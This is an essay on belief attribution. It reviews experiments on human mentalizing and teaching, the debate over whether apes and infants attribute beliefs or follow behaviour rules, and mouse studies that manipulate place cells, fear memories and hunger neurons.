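*Belief Neglect* (2025) reports experiments on when people make full inferences about someone's mind and when they avoid that effort. By default, participants ignored other agents' beliefs whenever they could predict behaviour without them. They became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that they couldn't do without considering them. Most people start out like the observer in the office example who assumes that Ann knows where the drinks are.

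This only partly supports what Andrews claims about prediction. An observer who ignores Ann's beliefs still thinks that she wants coffee, so they are not leaving out the mind altogether. Participants are also able to consider beliefs, since they learn to do so when a task demands it.

People may take shortcuts even when this makes them less accurate. In *Integrating specialist judgments with and without mentalizing* (2025), participants had to combine opinions from several specialists, each of whom knew about a different side of a problem. Doing this well requires thinking about what each specialist knows and how relevant that knowledge is to the question. Across two experiments, most participants relied on simpler rules, either because they didn't tend to reason about the specialists' knowledge or because they found it too hard.

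Teaching provides a stricter test, because a good teacher has to know what the learner doesn't know. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task in which a learner travels down a network of points connected by one-way links. Each point is worth some number of rewards, and the learner wants to collect as many as possible but knows only some of the links. The teacher sees the whole network and one path the learner took, and may then reveal a single link.

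A teacher who reasons about the learner's mind asks which links the learner may not know about, since that would explain why she took that path and not a better one. This is inverse planning again, applied to gaps in the learner's knowledge instead of Ann's mistaken beliefs. The teacher then reveals the link that would most improve the learner's next attempt, averaged over the possibilities for what she knows.

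An easier method is to add up the rewards at the two ends of each link and reveal the link with the highest total. This rule ignores the learner's path, so it can fail badly. Suppose she has just travelled between two points worth 6 each. If no other link scores more than 12, a teacher who follows the rule will point out the link she has just used.

The full report of this research, *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025), describes three experiments. In the first, some people's choices fitted reasoning about the learner and others' fitted simple rules. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a later study that gave the task to language models, adds that each person taught 40 learners, using 20 networks and their mirror images. It also reports that people's average scores formed two clusters,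 a higher one that matches reasoning about the learner and a lower one that matches the rules, so an average over everyone would describe hardly anybody.

The third experiment changed which method people used. Participants first practised for fifteen rounds. For some, the reward rule gave the same link as careful reasoning, while for others it gave a much worse one. Everyone was then tested on five networks where the rule gave poor choices. Those who had practised where the rule worked taught worse in this test than those who had practised where it failed.

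Before each practice choice, some participants were asked to mark three links that they thought the learner might not know. They taught better, even in the final test, when they were no longer asked to mark links. Marking the links with the highest rewards tended to have the opposite effect, pushing people towards the rule.

As far as the researchers report, participants never learned how their pupils did, so they couldn't have dropped the rule because they saw it fail. More likely, practice made one method or the other come to mind more easily. The lasting benefit of marking unknown links suggests that many people who teach by a rule can reason about the learner, but don't think to do so or don't want to make the effort. So a teacher's reliance on a rule is weak evidence about whether she could reason about the learner if given a small prompt.

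### Which beliefs people choose to mention

At any moment, Mary has thousands of beliefs, such as that the street is paved and that her bag has handles, but a neighbour who says what she is thinking will not mention either of these. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) asked how people choose which beliefs to mention.

In one experiment, 41 people watched animations of a player who searches boxes for coloured keys, which open the doors to a treasure. After each of 18 scenarios, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. The instructions did not ask for an explanation. If the player walks to box 1, "the player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" seems more natural to say than "the player believes box 2 is empty", even if both are true.

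Ying and colleagues scored the statements in three ways. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done. Informativity was how much it would tell a listener who could see the boxes but had drawn no conclusions from the player's movements. Causal relevance was how far the player's actions depended on the belief, and the researchers calculated it by intervening on the belief in their model. They asked how probable it was that the player would have acted differently without the belief (its necessity) and that the player would have acted the same with it (its sufficiency). If *n* is the probability that the player would have had the belief anyway, the score is

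[(1 − *n*) × necessity]ᵃ × [*n* × sufficiency]ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are weights fitted to people's rankings. Suppose we know that Ann wants coffee. Her belief that it is on the left is both necessary and sufficient for her going left, and its probability beforehand was 0.7. With both weights set to 1, the belief scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her belief that the office has doors scores zero, because she was certain to have it.

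| How the model ranked the statements | Correlation with people's rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity together | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the groups' rankings correlated 0.94, which is the best any model could be expected to do. Causal relevance alone came fairly close to that, and adding the other measures hardly helped.

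The causal relevance model has two adjustable weights, while the accuracy and informativity models have one each, but it also outperforms a model that combines those two and has the same number of weights. A more serious problem is that the combined model and the causal model ranked the statements very similarly (their correlation was also 0.81). A statement about a belief that causes an action is usually both true and informative. Ying and colleagues say that many of their scenarios do not separate the two accounts well.

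If the result holds up, it supports Andrews's idea that we attribute beliefs largely to explain, since people preferred explanatory beliefs even when nobody asked for an explanation. It also fits Curry's reading of ordinary talk. Causal relevance in this experiment means that the player's movement depends on the belief, and we can't tell from the rankings whether participants also thought the belief was something inside the player that generated the movement. A scenario with a backup reason like Mary's forgotten letter would be more informative.

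### Other people as computer programs

Mary's neighbour might also think of her as following a routine, such as "at eight, go to the shop; if it is closed, come home". *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases a prediction method on this idea. A language model is given a record of someone's moves in a simple grid world and writes short computer programs that might produce them. The method gives more weight to programs that fit the moves so far, then runs the best ones to predict what the person will do next. It does not have to infer what the person believes or wants.

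To test this on human behaviour, the researchers had ten people act out ten routines, such as patrolling the grid and moving blocks of a certain colour. Another 25 people watched the first twenty moves of a performance and predicted the next five. The programs predicted people's moves about as accurately as these observers did, and considerably better than a rival method that infers beliefs and goals by inverse planning.

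This is less impressive than it sounds, because the performers were following routines that the researchers had first written as programs, and such behaviour suits a method for finding programs. In everyday life, people might do the same thing every morning, or they might interrupt their routine because they remember that they left the oven on.

The method's accuracy also doesn't show that people predict in the same way, even though it matches theirs. The programs beat human observers on mechanical patterns such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at predicting someone patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. If people also looked for short programs of this kind, they would be expected to find the same routines easy or hard. Their advantage with the pink blocks suggests they had noticed what the performer was trying to achieve,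 although Jha and colleagues think a more capable language model might close the gap. They say that whether people use such programs to reason about one another still needs testing.

The contrast between programs and beliefs may also be less sharp than it seems. A program that sends Mary home if she sees a "closed" sign, and to the bakery if a friend recommends it, responds to information much as a believer would. Jha and colleagues observe that if beliefs are dispositions to act, as Ryle held, then working out the program that governs someone's behaviour amounts to working out her beliefs. A defender of inner causes would disagree, because two programs can produce the same moves in quite different ways. One might simply look up each move, as Block's look-up machine would.

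### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

In all these experiments except the one on teaching, the participants only watched or judged. Someone who wants to change what another person does has to find out what she knows and wants, then decide what to tell her. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that requires this.

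A persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four of them. The target prefers C at the start and would prefer B if it knew everything, so the persuader fails by telling it nothing or by telling it everything. The target will choose A only if the persuader tells it two particular facts and leaves out others that would change its mind again.

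In the first experiment, the target was a simple computer program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best option according to its own values and information. The 124 human persuaders could see the target's values and knowledge in some games and had to ask about them in others. They succeeded in 22% of the games in which they could see this information and 29% of those in which they had to ask. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a 10% success rate.

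The persuaders asked the target about its knowledge and values an average of 6.1 times per game when these were hidden, and 3.4 times when they were on the screen. They revealed about two and a half facts in both conditions, close to the two they needed. Someone who relied on a fixed rule, such as always praising A and criticising C, would have had no reason to ask more questions when the target's knowledge and values were hidden.

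Yet most attempts failed, and persuaders did no better when they could see what the target knew and wanted. They seem to have had more trouble working out which facts would change the target's choice than finding out what it knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues also caution that their figure for chance assumes that persuaders disclose information at random, and that a persuader might beat it with a simple rule that involves no planning about the target's mind.

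In a second experiment, people played the targets. The researchers gave each target a set of values and some of the facts, and promised a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. Human persuaders succeeded in 34% of the 44 games in which the target's mind was hidden and in 35% of the 62 games in which it was visible.

Those figures leave out many games. Each target chose a proposal before the persuader sent any messages. Of the 366 completed games, including those in which a language model was the persuader, the researchers excluded 182 because the target did not choose the best proposal according to the values on the screen. These targets may have been careless, made mistakes in adding up the values, or been influenced by their own opinions. An observer who knew what the targets had read and what they were supposed to want, and who reasoned from this without a mistake,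 would have predicted the wrong choice about half the time.

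## Whether apes and infants attribute beliefs or follow behaviour rules

Adults can tell a psychologist what they think Mary believes, but apes and infants can't. Psychologists therefore have to use where apes and infants look and what they reach for to judge whether they attribute beliefs at all. Like the neighbour, the psychologists are attributing mental states to someone whose mind they can't observe.

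### The logical problem

In 2001 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published an experiment on whether chimpanzees know what other chimpanzees know. A low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee waited behind doors on opposite sides of a room. An experimenter hid food in one of two cups between them, then let the low-ranking animal in first. It went for the food less often if the dominant animal had also watched the hiding than if it alone had watched. Sometimes the experimenter moved the food to the other cup after both had watched the hiding. Subordinates then went for the food more often if the dominant had missed the move. They also went for it more often if the dominant that had watched was replaced by one that had seen nothing. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) criticise the experiment in *Chimpanzee minds*.

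The subordinate may have reasoned that the dominant saw the food, so it knows where the food is and will go there. But to conclude that the dominant saw the food, the subordinate must first have noticed that the dominant was present and facing the right way. The subordinate could have skipped the reasoning about seeing and knowing, and relied on the rule that a dominant which was present and facing the food will go after it. This behaviour rule predicts the same result in every version of the experiment, including the one with a new dominant.

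*Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes a 2011 passage in which the philosopher Robert Lurz argues that an animal can attribute mental states only on the basis of things it can observe, so every hypothesis that it does so has "a complementary behavior-reading hypothesis" that uses the same observations. Philosophers call this the logical problem. According to *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lurz thinks it affects all existing research methods, whether the subjects are apes, monkeys, dolphins or crows.

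A single idea of seeing can be simpler than a long list of behaviour rules, but a category of behaviour can simplify the list just as much. Suppose a chimpanzee takes account of four cues, such as open eyes and a clear view, and can respond in three ways, such as hiding or holding back. It would need 4 × 3 = 12 rules to link every cue directly to every response. If it first used the cues to judge whether another animal had seen the food, it would need only 4 + 3 = 7 links. Povinelli and Vonk accept that such a reduction is possible in principle, but the middle step could instead be the behaviour category "it was there and turned towards the food", which would also leave 7 links. They add that a chimpanzee which thinks about seeing needs this category anyway, as its evidence, so crediting the animal with both is a less simple explanation.

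They also suggest why we are drawn to the richer interpretation. Humans may have evolved a way of thinking about minds on top of an older ability to classify and predict behaviour, which we share with chimpanzees. If so, chimpanzees would often behave as we do, and we would automatically explain their behaviour as we explain our own.

The argument that apes may only be following behaviour rules applies to children as well. Andrews points out in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (2005) that a four-year-old who has learned that people look for things where they left them can pass the false-belief task without thinking about what the character in the story believes. She argues that we must not hold chimpanzees to a higher standard than children. In a blog post, *Explaining without language*, she adds that the existence of another explanation is no evidence that chimpanzees don't attribute mental states.

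### Private experience of a barrier

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round the problem in 1998. In Povinelli and Vonk's version, a chimpanzee plays with two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one when it is over her head, but not through the red one. She then meets two people, each wearing one of the buckets, and can beg for food from either. She can't tell from the colours alone who can see, and she has never watched anyone act while wearing either bucket, so she should have no rule about how such people behave. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has probably used her own experience to judge what that person can see.

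Atsushi Senju and colleagues tested 18-month-old infants in 2011. Some infants had worn an opaque blindfold, and others a trick blindfold that looked the same but let them see. All of them then watched a film in which a woman saw someone hide an object. She put on a blindfold, and the object then disappeared. Only infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked in advance at the place where she would wrongly search.

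Earlier tests with chimpanzees gave mixed results. The chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person whose visor they knew to be transparent. But when competing for food, they correctly chose to steal from behind an opaque screen rather than a similar one they had seen through.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), combined this idea with a false-belief test. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans. For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape food and other objects beside a white cloth screen and then behind it. Some apes had an opaque screen and others had one they could see through up close, but the two looked identical from a distance.

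On a later day, after a short reminder, every ape watched the same film. An ape-like character hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man hurries behind the screen, and the character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that thinks he saw nothing from behind the screen should expect him to try the box where the object was first hidden. An ape that thinks he saw everything should have no particular expectation, because both boxes are empty.

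The researchers measured how long each ape looked at each box during the reach, and calculated a score:

(time on first box − time on second box) / (time on both)

Apes that knew the screen was opaque scored significantly above zero, while the others scored close to zero (*P* = 0.033 for the difference between groups). The eleven apes in the opaque group that had not taken this form of false-belief test before scored 0.52 on average, which means they spent about 76% of their looking time on the first box.

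This is the best evidence that apes use their own experience to work out what others can see, but it is not strong. Seventeen of the 47 apes never looked at either box, so the result comes from 30 animals. The groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, the other measure the researchers had planned to use. With two measures, statisticians often require *P* to be below 0.025, and this result would miss that threshold. The test is at least hard enough for dogs to fail it, according to the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

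### What a defender of behaviour rules can still say

Kano and colleagues concede that a more complicated rule would fit their results. The apes might have learned whether the cloth blocks a line of sight, and combined this with a rule that people search for an object where it was when they last had a clear line of sight to it. An ape using this rule would be reasoning about geometry, without any idea that the man has an experience of seeing.

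Andrews had made a similar objection to the bucket test. A chimpanzee wearing a dark bucket may find that she bumps into things and can't pick up what she wants. She could conclude that anyone wearing it is helpless, and so not worth begging from. Similarly, a person who falls ill after eating a berry can expect it to make others ill without thinking about their minds. The objection is weaker against Kano and colleagues' experiment, in which the apes watched an experimenter move things behind a screen and had little chance to learn that the screen made anyone clumsy.

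To test whether chimpanzees track only lines of sight, researchers need cases where what someone sees depends on more than a clear line of sight. Kano and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Lurz and others, in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, as evidence that chimpanzees understand more than lines of sight. Lurz also recommends using illusions. Some chimpanzees can choose the larger of two grapes even when a magnifying lens makes the smaller one look bigger. If they also expected a rival who didn't know about the lens to choose the smaller grape, lines of sight couldn't explain that expectation, because the rival would have a clear view of both grapes.

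Someone could invent a further rule to cover even this. But an ape that correctly took account of screens, mirrors and lenses would be treating others as we do when we say that they see things. On the pattern view, the ape would thereby understand seeing, and the "rule" would be another name for that understanding. On the inner-cause view, researchers would still have to find out what the ape's brain represents. The two views therefore disagree about whether an ape really attributes beliefs, just as they disagree about whether Mary really has them.

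Andrews thinks researchers should stop relying on predictions and give chimpanzees something to explain. They could, for example, secretly replace a see-through bucket with an opaque one that looks the same. A chimpanzee who saw another stumbling about while wearing the bucket might inspect it to find out whether the other could see through it. This fits her view that people attribute beliefs mainly to explain surprising behaviour, but the chimpanzee might only be checking the bucket for a physical fault.

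### Accounts between rules and beliefs

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra propose an alternative to both belief attribution and simple rules. They argue that infants first understand actions by taking the teleological stance, which relates an action to its goal and to the obstacles in its way. The infant expects an agent to reach the goal by the most efficient route the situation allows. This is like inverse planning, except that the goal and the obstacles are features of the world as the infant sees it, not things the agent wants or believes.

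In a 1995 experiment, Gergely, Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large one. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. They had apparently expected it to take the shorter route. A rule such as "it always jumps" would have led them to expect the opposite. However, someone who took only the teleological stance, predicting actions from goals and the actual situation, would expect Maxi to go where the chocolate really is rather than where he left it.

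Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that humans have a fast but limited system for following belief-like states, and that adults also have a slower, more flexible one for thinking about beliefs proper. The fast system records where an agent last encountered an object, meaning where it was last in her field of view, and predicts that she will act as if it were still there. This is enough to predict that Maxi will go to the cupboard. Kano and colleagues accept that such a system would also explain their apes' behaviour.

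The limited system should make a particular kind of mistake, because it records where an agent last encountered an object but not what the agent took the object to be. Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this in 2013 with a toy robot that was blue on one side and red on the other. Suppose a man who wants a blue robot sees its blue side as it moves into the right-hand box. The robot then turns around out of his sight and travels to the left-hand box with its red side towards him. He will think there are two robots and look for the blue one on the right. The limited system has registered a single robot on the left, so it will predict that he goes left. Low and Watts reported that adults correctly said where he would look, but their eye movements did not anticipate it. Nobody had tried such a test on apes when Kano and colleagues published their results.

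Heyes offers a more sceptical account, submentalising, in which general processes such as attention and memory produce behaviour that looks like an understanding of minds. She suggested, for example, that Senju's infants with the trick blindfold may have found the woman's blindfold less distracting, and so were more likely to notice the object being taken away. The two groups of infants would then look in different places without thinking about what she could see. Kano and colleagues checked for this and found that both groups of apes had paid similar attention to the screen and to the moves. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) had already repeated an earlier ape experiment with something inanimate in place of the actor. Kano and colleagues report that the results of this control were evidence against the idea that general cues explain the apes'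 behaviour.

With Rory Devine, Apperly and Butterfill have since turned from what people can represent to how well they do it. They point out that Maxi could reasonably look in the other cupboard if he knew that his mother always put chocolate there. Listeners ignore this possibility because they know how such stories work. In ordinary life, people have to rely on assumptions they share with those around them. On this account, someone who is good at attributing mental states thinks of plausible candidates and selects one that others, including the person being interpreted, would accept, much as a good guest chooses a suitable present.

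Attributing beliefs may require background assumptions as well as the concept of belief. This could explain why some adults are better at it than others, even though nearly all of them understand what a belief is. It also makes failures by apes harder to interpret, since an ape watching a human in a film may have the concept but lack the assumptions. However, people can agree on why someone acted and still be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave incorrect reasons for choosing their stockings, though an onlooker would readily have accepted them.

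### Repeating the infant experiments

From 2005, several experiments seemed to show that children understand false beliefs long before they can pass the test with Maxi. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when a woman reached for a toy's new location without having seen the toy being moved. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that most of twenty 25-month-olds looked in advance at the window through which an agent with a false belief would reach.

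Southgate and colleagues used two versions of their film. In one, the agent watches a puppet move a ball from the left-hand box to the right-hand box, then turns away while the puppet removes it. A child who looks at the last place the ball was will seem to understand her belief. In the other, the agent turns away before the ball moves from left to right, so a child using the same strategy will look at the wrong box. Succeeding in both versions therefore requires more than looking at the ball's last location.

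Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the experiment with the original films, and two of the original authors took part. The researchers tested 160 two-year-olds and excluded 70 for inattention or other problems. Before the test, the remaining 90 watched a simple scene in which the agent knew where the ball was. Only 49 (54%) correctly anticipated which window she would use, little better than chance. Of those 49, only 22 anticipated correctly when her belief was false.

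The test failed to get children to predict what someone would do even when that person knew where the ball was, so it can't measure whether they understand someone who doesn't know. The result therefore doesn't show that two-year-olds lack an understanding of belief, but Kampis and colleagues concluded that the 2007 experiment could no longer serve as evidence that children understand belief early.

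Other attempts had also failed. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, found no effect in 48 two- and three-year-olds, or in another 78 children aged about 25 months. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) measured surprise and found that 18-month-olds had no clear expectation about a person with a false belief. They suggested that infants this age may keep track of who knows something and who doesn't, without representing what a mistaken person believes.

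An international group, including researchers from both the original experiments and the failed replications, then tested this simpler ability. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Zimmer, one of the researchers, gives the full account in a dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025).

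Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In four practice trials, the bear saw which box the mouse entered and followed it. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either saw the move or had gone away before the mouse reached either box. The researchers measured where people looked during the four seconds when the bear was inside the tunnel. The table shows the share of this looking that went to the exit by the mouse's box, as estimated by their statistical models:

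| | Last practice trial | Bear saw where the mouse went | Bear did not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 62% | 56% | 66% |

Adults clearly distinguished a bear that knew where a mouse was from one that did not. Toddlers looked more at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The data were about 21 times as likely under a model in which toddlers' looking differed between the conditions as under one in which it didn't. Toddlers' first looks tended in the same direction, but the evidence was weak.

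Unlike Kampis and colleagues' result, this one can't easily be explained by a failure to anticipate anything, since toddlers did anticipate the bear in the practice trials. But they may have struggled to follow the story. While the mouse changed boxes, adults shifted their gaze between the two animals about two and a half times on average, and toddlers only a little more than once. Toddlers who kept watching the mouse could easily have missed what the bear saw. The researchers also consider whether the children were bored by the fifth similar chase, or expected the mouse to signal its hiding place so that the game could continue. None of these explanations has direct support, though the gaze shifts make it more plausible that toddlers struggled to follow the story.

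The adults' success doesn't prove that they reasoned about beliefs either. A bear that never saw the mouse enter a box can only guess, so adults reasoning about its beliefs should have looked equally at the exits. Instead they favoured the wrong exit, as if they were using the rule that researchers at Arizona State University attribute to young children, that whoever doesn't know gets it wrong. A rule about where agents go after facing something would also predict the results when the bear saw the move, so the logical problem remains.

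These findings weaken the case that infants attribute beliefs, especially the part that rests on anticipatory looking. Zimmer notes that this method had supplied the most evidence, and cites Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy's 2018 survey of 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications. Senju's blindfold experiment used the same method. A habit of looking at an object's last location can't explain its result, because both groups watched the same film, but the result depends on a measure that has often failed with older children. Andrews's 2012 claim that there was no good evidence of infants attributing beliefs is easier to defend now than it was then.

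Some evidence comes from methods that don't measure anticipation. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. Two agents watched someone try to get one of two toys from a pair of boxes. While she was away, the toys changed places, sometimes with the agents watching and sometimes not. When she came back, one agent opened the box with the toy she wanted and the second opened the other box. The toddlers' preference between the agents depended on whether the agents had seen the toys change places, so toddlers may judge helpers by the helpers' intentions and not only by the outcome.

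If other laboratories can reproduce this finding, toddlers may keep track of what others have seen when deciding whom to like, even if they don't use that information to predict where a bear will come out. To test this, Schuwerk's group has suggested an easier version of the chase, in which the bear stays in view throughout and either watches the mouse or falls asleep.

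## Whether belief-like and desire-like states can be found and changed in the brain

Psychologists who study apes and toddlers have to infer mental states from behaviour, but neuroscientists can sometimes find a state in an animal's brain, change it and see what the animal does next. Most of these experiments use mice, and they concern what motivates the mouse, not what it thinks about others.

Suppose a neuroscientist could do the same with Mary. To show that her belief about the shop is an inner cause of her walk, an experiment would have to meet four conditions:

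1. Researchers have found a state in her brain and can say what it is about, using evidence they collected before they changed it.
2. They change that state and as little else as possible.
3. Her behaviour changes in a way that makes sense given the new content and her other goals. If they make her believe the shop is shut, she will go elsewhere if she wants bread. If she has been avoiding the shopkeeper, she will feel free to walk past.
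4. The same change shows up in different tasks. For instance, she also tells her sister on the telephone that the shop is shut.

What a belief leads someone to do depends on their goals, which distinguishes it from a mere trigger. An electrode that makes Mary's leg kick acts on a cause of the kick, but a state that leads to the same movement whatever she wants isn't a belief.

### Place cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire mainly when the rat is in one particular place. One of these place cells may fire near the door of a cage and another in the far corner. For decades the evidence was mostly correlational. Researchers could tell where an animal was from its place cells, but not whether its behaviour depended on them.

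In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues tested this with mice running on a wheel through a virtual corridor two metres long. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a zone near the far end, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. A trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the back wall. The mice succeeded on about 61% of trials.

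The researchers recorded about 600 neurons per session and worked out which were place cells and where each one fired. They had used a virus to make the neurons sensitive to light, so they could switch on a chosen group for one second whenever the mouse was about halfway along the corridor.

| Cells switched on halfway along | Licking at that point | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|
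| Place cells for the reward zone | More than usual | Less than usual |
| Place cells for the start of the corridor | No more than usual | More than usual |
| Neurons that were not place cells | No more than usual | No clear change |

Activating only about 15 reward-zone cells on average was enough to make mice lick in the wrong place (*P* = 0.0098, from 12 sessions with eight mice). Just any extra activity in the hippocampus would not have had the same effect, because the light activated more neurons in the sessions in the last row than in the others.

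This experiment clearly meets the condition about content, since the researchers knew which place each cell went with before they switched it on. It is less successful at changing only one state. The light probably reached some neurons outside the researchers' view, the stimulated cells suppressed others, and many place cells fired in different places afterwards. We should expect a change of belief to have some knock-on effects, as Mary would revise several plans if she heard that the shop had closed. But these effects make it harder to say which change in the brain altered the behaviour. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, a 2025 paper on cells that were active during learning, provides some evidence that light can evoke patterns which also occur naturally.

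The results make sense if the mice acted as though they were somewhere else. A mouse that thinks it is in the reward zone should lick, and one that thinks it is near the start should run too far. However, reward-zone cells normally fire while a mouse is slowing down and licking, and start-zone cells while it is running fast, so the light may only have triggered the movements that usually go with each group. This explains the licking well but the overshooting less well, because the mice ran past a zone that began about half a metre beyond where the light came on. Robinson and colleagues suggest that on some trials the mice tracked how far they had run, and that the light set this estimate back.

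Every mouse in the experiment was thirsty. To rule out the simpler explanation, that the cells merely trigger licking, someone would have to vary what the mice want. If the cells do more than that, then in mice retrained to expect an unpleasant puff of air in the reward zone, the same cells should cause hurrying on or holding back instead of licking.

Evidence also suggests that the importance of these cells varies with the task. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026), researchers silenced part of the hippocampus while animals were deciding where to go. The animals needed that part to work out where the goal lay in the arena, but not when they could rely on directions relative to their own bodies. Mary could likewise get to the shop by turning left at her gate, without thinking about where the shop is. *Execution of new trajectories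 toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal while the hippocampus is out of action. Activity in place cells therefore can't be the only thing that guides an animal to a place it knows.

### An implanted fear

A place cell's activity mostly reflects where the animal is now, but Mary can believe that a street is dangerous while she is at home. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, produced something closer to this kind of belief by making mice afraid of a box where nothing bad had happened to them.

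They used mice whose active neurons would start making a light-sensitive protein, but only while a certain drug was missing from their food. The experiment took several days:

1. The researchers removed the drug and let each mouse explore box A, so that neurons active there became sensitive to light. Then they put the drug back.
2. The next day they gave the mouse electric shocks in a different box, B, while using light to reactivate the neurons from box A.
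3. On the following two days they put the mouse back in box A and in a third box, C, and measured how much it froze, as frightened mice do.

The eight mice with the light-sensitive protein froze much more in box A than they had before the shocks, but not in box C. Six mice without the protein showed no such increase in either box. When the researchers labelled neurons active in box C instead, mice became afraid of C and not of A, so the fear depended on which box the labelled neurons had been active in. The method has also worked with much older memories. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers labelled neurons while 17-day-old mice explored a box, and reactivated them during shocks more than six weeks later. The mice, now adults, then froze in the box they had explored as infants.

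Ramirez and colleagues also tested for the fear in a second kind of behaviour. They labelled neurons while mice explored one of two connected chambers, then reactivated those neurons while shocking the mice somewhere else. Given a choice between the chambers, these mice spent more time in the other one, while mice without the protein spent equal time in both. The same change therefore made mice freeze in one situation and avoid a place in another, which partly meets the condition about different tasks.

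The intervention again had a side effect: the mice were less afraid than usual of box B, where they had been shocked. The method failed when the researchers labelled neurons in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. In that part, about 30% of the active neurons were the same in boxes A and C, compared with about 1% in the part where the method worked. The researchers suspect that the neighbouring part relies more on when neurons fire than on which ones fire.

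The paper's title calls this memory false, and only something with content can be false. But Alex Rosenberg could describe the experiment without mentioning content. In his interview with Marshall, he says that neural circuits direct behaviour by the "boring old conditioning processes behaviorists discovered". On this description, activity in one set of neurons became linked to a fear response, and returning to box A triggered that response.

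As with his account of Mary's trips to the shop, this may explain how the state arose without settling whether it is a belief. The state would look like a belief, and not just a link to fear, if a mouse combined it with other things it knew and wanted, for example by entering box A anyway to reach food, but the experimenters gave the mice no such reason to enter.

### Switching on hunger

Experiments on desire come closer to changing one state without changing what the animal knows. In mice, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make, becomes more active when the animal has gone without food.

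Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, used light to activate hunger neurons for an hour in well-fed mice with no food in reach. When food arrived, the mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. In another test, mice had to press a lever for food, and each pellet required more presses than the one before. Mice whose hunger neurons had been activated beforehand pressed that lever 223 times on average, but pressed a lever that produced nothing only 28 times, so they evidently weren't just more restless.

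In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant they could get food by poking their nose into one port, and that another tone meant they could get water from a second port. Hungry mice correctly completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials, while thirsty mice completed 28% and 70%. The researchers then gave five well-fed mice a drug that switched on their hunger neurons, and the share of food trials they completed rose from 22% to 65%.

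These results fit the condition about goals better than the place-cell results do. The hunger neurons don't specify a lever or a port, so the mice had to combine the new state with what they already knew about getting food, as Mary combines her wish for bread with her belief about the shop. The same neurons also make mice eat food in front of them, so the effect extends across several tasks.

The state also seems to concern food in particular. Mamaligas and colleagues recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, and found that switching on hunger strengthened their response to the food tone but not to the water tone. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) report in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* that switching on hunger also strengthened the dopamine response to food itself, but not to a plastic tube, and weakened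 the response to cocaine. The response to a new kind of chocolate pellet was modest at first and grew once the mice had tried it. Hunger therefore becomes directed at more specific objects through learning, and Mary's wish for a fresh loaf from the corner shop presumably requires much more of it.

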